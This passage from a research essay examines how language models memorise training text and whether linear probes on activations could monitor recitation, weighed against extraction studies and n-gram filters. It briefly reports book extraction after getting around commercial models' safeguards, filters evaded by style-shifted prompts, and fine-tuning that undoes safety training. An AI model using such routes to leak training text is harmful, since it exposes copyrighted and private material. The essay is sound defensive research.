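| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The deleted components are not specific to recitation. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model repeated the original reasoning verbatim but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

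The curvature explanation predicts many directions, roughly one or more per passage. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) is consistent with this, reporting that heavy memorisation in small models makes updates increasingly local to individual training examples. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) continues the curvature approach and cites Merullo and colleagues as the most closely related work.

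Merullo and colleagues also report that at layer 22, the component of the activation in the flatter half of the directions was 23 per cent larger for memorised text than for other text. However, this is a difference in size across many directions. The components for two memorised passages could be equally large but point in opposite directions, so the result doesn't show that a linear probe could separate memorised text from other text.

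### How scattered storage can produce one signal

Most of this evidence suggests that models store memorised passages in many places and retrieve them in several ways. A single direction could still detect them all if a later layer combined the results.

Take again the eight memorised passages with separate orthogonal marks $u_1$ to $u_8$, where a probe trained on seven misses the eighth. The model has trained on all eight, so a later layer could add up the marks and write the total along a new direction $c$, at right angles to the rest:

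$$h' = h + \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{8} u_i \cdot h\Big)\, c$$

The activation for passage $i$ changes from $u_i$ to $u_i + c$. Fitting a difference of means to the first seven passages and a set of unmarked controls now gives $(u_1 + \dots + u_7)/7 + c$. Without rescaling this vector, the eighth passage projects onto it at 1 and the controls at 0. The threshold is 4/7 (about 0.57), so the probe now correctly classifies the eighth passage, which was not used to fit it.

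Projecting out the direction $c$ would stop the probe from detecting memorised text, but the model could still reproduce that text using $u_1$ to $u_8$. This might explain Rupa and Andy's result for Pythia-70M.

The most obvious reason for a model to compute such a total is to set its confidence, because it should give the next word a high probability whenever some mechanism has reliably identified that word. The direction $c$ would then represent confidence, and memorisation would be only one of several causes of it.

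In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Aryan Chowdhury and Riza Batista-Navarro give some evidence that recitation doesn't depend on one narrow set of attention heads. When they removed 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, the number of sequences the model could recite when given 16 tokens fell from 5,590 to 315. Removing a different selection of 558 heads reduced the number to 1,334.

Yet the heads were more coordinated on memorised text, where more of them put nearly all their attention on a single token and they agreed more often on which one. The model was also far more confident. In Pythia-2.8B, the average gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens was 8.79 on memorised text and 2.01 on other text. A gap of 8.79 makes the top token about 6,600 times as likely as the runner-up, compared with about 7 times for a gap of 2.01. Removing heads cut the gap on memorised text to 3.60 and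 hardly changed the gap on other text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro call this evidence correlational and leave a comparison with equally predictable unmemorised text to future work.

Even this gap doesn't automatically give a single direction, because the two tokens it compares change from word to word. Apart from a final rescaling, the gap is the last activation projected onto the difference between those tokens' output vectors, so the direction changes with them. A direction shared across words requires the model to represent its certainty separately too, as Slonski's unit 1668 appears to do in Pythia 1B.

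A larger model partway through training may be the best place to look for a direction that captures more than confidence. Eichin and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict which of 128 sequences Pythia-6.9B would be able to recite at the end of training. At step 10,000, a classifier that used only the loss was right 77.3 per cent of the time. Adding measurements of how weight updates affected each sequence raised this to 88.3 per cent, and the loss-only classifier did not catch up until the final checkpoint. These measurements came from gradients, and it is not yet known whether a probe on activations could find the same additional information.

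## What a linear direction would do for detecting leaks

A company that runs a language model could use a memorisation direction to catch copied text while the model is still writing it. How much this would help depends on how often models recite training text, and on whether a probe detects it better than a plain search for copied words.

### How much training text models reproduce

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening words of a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers had got around their safeguards. The scores count only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for the first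 Harry Potter book:

| Model | Share of book reproduced | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Harry Potter is an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily, but most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent of the book or less. Even the 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced came to about 3,700 words. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended, and none of the models could continue even its opening.

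In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported high reproduction rates for many more books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then tested them on books left out of the fine-tuning. The models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book, but this figure counts every run of five matching words in any of 100 attempts per excerpt.

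Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that five words is far too short a match. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, about 37 words, and the summaries in the prompts could have supplied many of the shorter matches. Cooper, who also worked on the study with Ahmed, points out that GPT-4o scored 19.4 per cent on *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, a result the paper treated as almost no extraction.

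A breakdown by length supports much of this criticism. Models fine-tuned on one author and tested on others covered 48.5 per cent of a book on average. Runs of five to nine words made up 76.6 per cent of that coverage, and runs of 50 words or more made up only 5.6 per cent, or just under 3 per cent of the average book. But runs of 50 words or more from GPT-4o covered 68.9 per cent of *Coraline*, which neither chance nor the prompts can explain.

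All of these experiments were designed to make models recite, so they are weak evidence of how often models recite in everyday use. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that three open models, given the start of a training document, reproduced the next 50 tokens in 1.0 to 2.2 per cent of attempts. The everyday rate is probably lower, because users seldom begin with the exact words of a training document.

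The rate also depends heavily on repetition. For one of the models, Comma, it was 0.9 per cent for passages that occurred once in the training data and 48.5 per cent for passages that occurred at least ten times. Only 26 of the 1,000 prompts came from the second group, but they produced nearly three fifths of the recitations.

### A monitor that reads activations

The monitor would work as follows. For each token $t$ that the model generates, it projects the activation at a chosen layer onto the direction:

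$$s_t = w \cdot h_t$$

If $s_t$ stays above a threshold for, say, ten tokens in a row, the monitor raises an alarm. The system then either blocks the output or goes back to the start of the run and samples again. It has to hold back the latest ten tokens so that the user doesn't see them before the monitor has checked them. Ten tokens is well short of the 50 that researchers usually require to count text as memorised, so the alarm would come early enough to prevent a long recitation.

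Projecting an activation onto the direction adds negligible computation. An activation in Pythia 1B has 2,048 numbers, so the projection takes about 4,000 multiplications and additions. Running the model on the token takes about two billion operations, or two per parameter.

The monitor needs access to the activations but not to the training data, so it would suit someone running an open model whose developer has kept the data private. It would not work for outsiders who can use a commercial model only through the company's interface, as Ahmed and colleagues did, without access even to the token probabilities.

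Resampling works worst on the passages that a model knows best. In Rupa and Andy's experiment with GPT-2 Medium, the average log-probability of the memorised texts ranged from −0.54 to −0.002 per token. At −0.002, the chance of drawing the same 20 tokens again is

$$e^{-0.002 \times 20} \approx 0.96$$

so the model would need about 25 attempts on average to write anything different. At −0.54, the chance is only about 1 in 50,000. A system that always picks the most likely token would produce the same text every time.

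Repeated attempts also give the detector more opportunities to miss. Let $q$ be the chance that an attempt is a recitation, $r$ the share of recitations that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of new outputs that it wrongly rejects. If the system resamples until an output passes, the share of released outputs that are recitations is

$$\frac{q(1-r)}{q(1-r) + (1-q)(1-f)}$$

With $r$ = 0.99 and $f$ = 0.01, this is 1 per cent when $q$ is 0.5 but 16 per cent when $q$ is 0.95. Blocking the first attempt outright would let through just under 1 per cent when $q$ is 0.95. The calculation assumes that the detector's misses are independent from one attempt to the next. A detector that recognises a passage every time would not let it through on a later attempt.

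In *Preventing Memorized Completions Through White-Box Filtering*, Patel and Wang (2024) trained probes to detect when a model was reciting training data, then rejected those outputs and sampled again. No other study comes as close to the practical question of catching recitation as it happens. The probes outperformed text classifiers in a wide range of generalisation tests and needed fewer examples and parameters. Patel and Wang do not specify in their abstract whether the probes were linear, or whether the unmemorised examples were the model's own new writing. The second point matters more because a monitor would have to distinguish recitation from new writing by the same model.

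A text classifier uses only the words, so it has no information about which passages a particular model has memorised. If a probe generalises better than a text classifier, the model's activations probably add information, but that information could simply be the model's confidence. A filter that uses only the token probabilities would be a harder baseline to beat, and it wouldn't need a linear direction.

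*ISACL* (2025) describes a related method that reads the model's internal states before it starts writing. If that worked reliably, the system could refuse a request without generating and discarding the copied text.

Any such probe would need upkeep. According to *RePCS* (2025), some detectors that use internal states depend on thousands of labelled examples and need retraining whenever the underlying model changes. A probe may also fail on unfamiliar material. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested probes for made-up statements and found that they performed close to chance on data unlike their training data. Rupa and Andy's probe had a similar problem at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, where it recognised licences but not Python or pseudo-Latin.

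### False alarms when recitation is rare

Even an accurate monitor can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. If $\pi$ is the share of outputs that are recitations, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

If one output in 1,000 is a recitation, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of recitations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of new outputs, only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Out of a million outputs, it would flag 990 recitations and 9,990 new texts. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of new outputs, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and about 91 per cent of all its alarms would be correct.

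| Share of outputs that are recitations | Correct alarms at 1% false alarms | Correct alarms at 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 67% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9% |

The first row is close to the rate for models given the start of a training document. The other two rows are probably more realistic for ordinary use.

These rates apply to whole outputs, but the probe scores every token. If it wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of tokens, independently of one another, and a single flag raised an alarm, about 5 per cent of new 500-token outputs would trigger one.

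Requiring several high scores in a row should help, but only so much, because errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together. When Zhang and colleagues required two high scores in a row, their probe still responded to half of the ordinary sequences. Most ordinary sequences crossed their single-token threshold, so if one sequence in 1,000 were a recitation, only about one alarm in 800 would be correct. They built the probe to correct the model's activations rather than to raise alarms, so a stricter threshold might do much better.

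Showing that a probe has a low false-alarm rate requires a lot of new text. If the probe raises no false alarms on $n$ independent unmemorised texts, the 95 per cent upper limit on its true rate is about $3/n$. Establishing a rate below 0.01 per cent therefore requires about 30,000 such texts with no false alarms. A perfect score on 30 texts would only rule out rates above about 10 per cent, and Rupa and Andy's largest pool contained 30 memorised passages.

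A developer can easily generate 30,000 outputs but has to confirm that they are new, most obviously by searching the training data. The monitor can run without that data but is hard to calibrate properly without it. Cooper suggests using books published after the end of training as a negative control for extraction studies. Such books would also work here, but they would make a probe that responds to the age of a text appear to have fewer false alarms than it does.

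### Searching for copied words

A developer who has the training data could search it for the model's output instead of using a probe. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramer and colleagues (2023) built a filter that does this during generation. They put every run of $k$ tokens from the training data into a database. The filter stops the model from choosing any token that would complete one of these runs, so the output cannot contain $k$ consecutive tokens from the training data.

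Training data still leaked out, because prompts that asked for a slightly different style easily got past the filter, and sometimes the original prompts did too. If $k$ is 10 and the model changes every tenth token of a passage, the longest exact match is nine tokens, so the filter does not detect the copying even though 90 per cent of the passage is the same. The filter can even cause such near-copies, because a model that cannot use the next memorised word may substitute another and continue reciting.

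A probe might catch some leaks that an exact search misses. Slonski's probe still detected memorised speeches with added full stops, which would defeat an exact search. But it missed speeches reworded throughout the prompt, so a thorough paraphrase would probably escape both methods, even though it could still reveal private information such as someone's medical history.

When an exact search finds a match, the result is easier to trust than a probe's score. With a full index of the training data, a person can also find the source document and check it. A developer with the data would most plausibly use the probe to choose which outputs to put through a slower search for near-copies. With the 1 per cent false-alarm rate above, the probe would send about 1.1 per cent of outputs to that search, including 99 per cent of the recitations. False alarms would use some computing time but would not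 block any legitimate text.

Some commercial systems already filter out recitation. During the book experiments, Google's interface for Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty response with a link to documentation about preventing recitation of copyrighted material. A probe would be worth adding only if it improved on such filters.

### What an alarm would prove

Even if the monitor detected recitation perfectly, a high score would not prove that a particular text was in the training data. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* gives an example from Pythia 6.9B. The prompt is part of a list of medical abbreviations that ends at "SGOT:". The model correctly continues with "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and then begins the entry for ALT, another liver enzyme. The continuation matches a training document word for word, but a model that knows the abbreviations could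 write it without having memorised that document.

A model can also memorise a text from other documents. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, who had shown that models can complete passages deleted from their training data, also designed datasets that teach a model to complete a chosen text without containing it, under any reasonable rule that defines membership by the length of the overlap. The training examples can be, for instance, fragments of the text or copies with missing tokens and altered capitals. A monitor would be right to flag the model's completion as a recitation, but the flag would not prove that the original text was in the training data.

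Cooper reports that plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs have asked about using extraction results in copyright cases. A probe's score would add little in such a case. If the output matches a distinctive passage for hundreds of words, the match is much stronger evidence than the score. If it matches for only five words, a high score could come from any of the things that resemble memorisation.

A low score does not prove that a text was absent from the training data either. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training sequences, so a recitation detector should give low scores to at least nine tenths of the training data. Membership probes are meant to detect the rest, but on random splits most do little better than guessing.

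A model can also be temporarily unable to reproduce text it has memorised. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) tracked complex passages that Pythia 1B had seen only once. They gave the model 32 tokens from a passage and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the true next 64. As training continued, this number rose and fell with no overall trend. The model could not reproduce some passages at step 10,000 but could by step 19,000, without having seen them again. Adding random noise to the weights could also make the model reproduce such passages.

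Some of these recoveries may have come from similar text elsewhere in the data. In one example, the model recovered the words "or party in question" from a website disclaimer, a type of text with many near-duplicates. Duan and colleagues removed passages that shared a run of at least 30 tokens with other training text, but shorter overlaps could remain. A useful test would be to run a probe on the recovered passages at step 10,000. If the probe already gave them high scores, it would be detecting memories that a test of the model's output misses.

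Safety training can hide memorised text in a similar way. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B readily reproduced text from books, while the chat version hardly did. Fine-tuning the chat version on novels by Haruki Murakami restored most of the ability, even for books by other authors. If a monitor raised no alarms during normal use of the chat version, that would therefore reveal very little about what the model had memorised.

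Many correct alarms would also be for harmless text. The published probes learned to detect licences, famous speeches and disclaimers, so a monitor built from them would presumably flag all three. But the MIT licence requires anyone who redistributes the software to include the licence text, and a user who asks for the Gettysburg Address wants the exact words. The Comma results suggest this would be a common problem, because most of that model's recitations came from passages with at least ten copies in the training data, and many of those passages are probably boilerplate.

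In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) found the same conflict when they trained models to prefer paraphrases of memorised passages to the originals. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of book excerpts that the model largely reproduced fell from 15.6 to 1.6 per cent, but its success at quoting well-known books and poems on request also fell, from 26.5 to 1.5 per cent. They take the results as a sign that the model can internally distinguish memorised text from paraphrases. But a model that had only learned to avoid its most probable wording might behave similarly.

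They had more success when they also trained a chat model, Tulu3-8B, to follow an instruction about whether copying was allowed. With copying allowed, it quoted almost as well as before (27.5 per cent, compared with 28.0). When told not to copy, it reproduced 7.6 per cent of web excerpts, down from 19.9. A memorisation direction alone could not show whether copying is acceptable, because that depends on the request and on who owns the text. The monitor would also need a list of texts that anyone may reproduce and a way to detect when the user has asked for a quotation.
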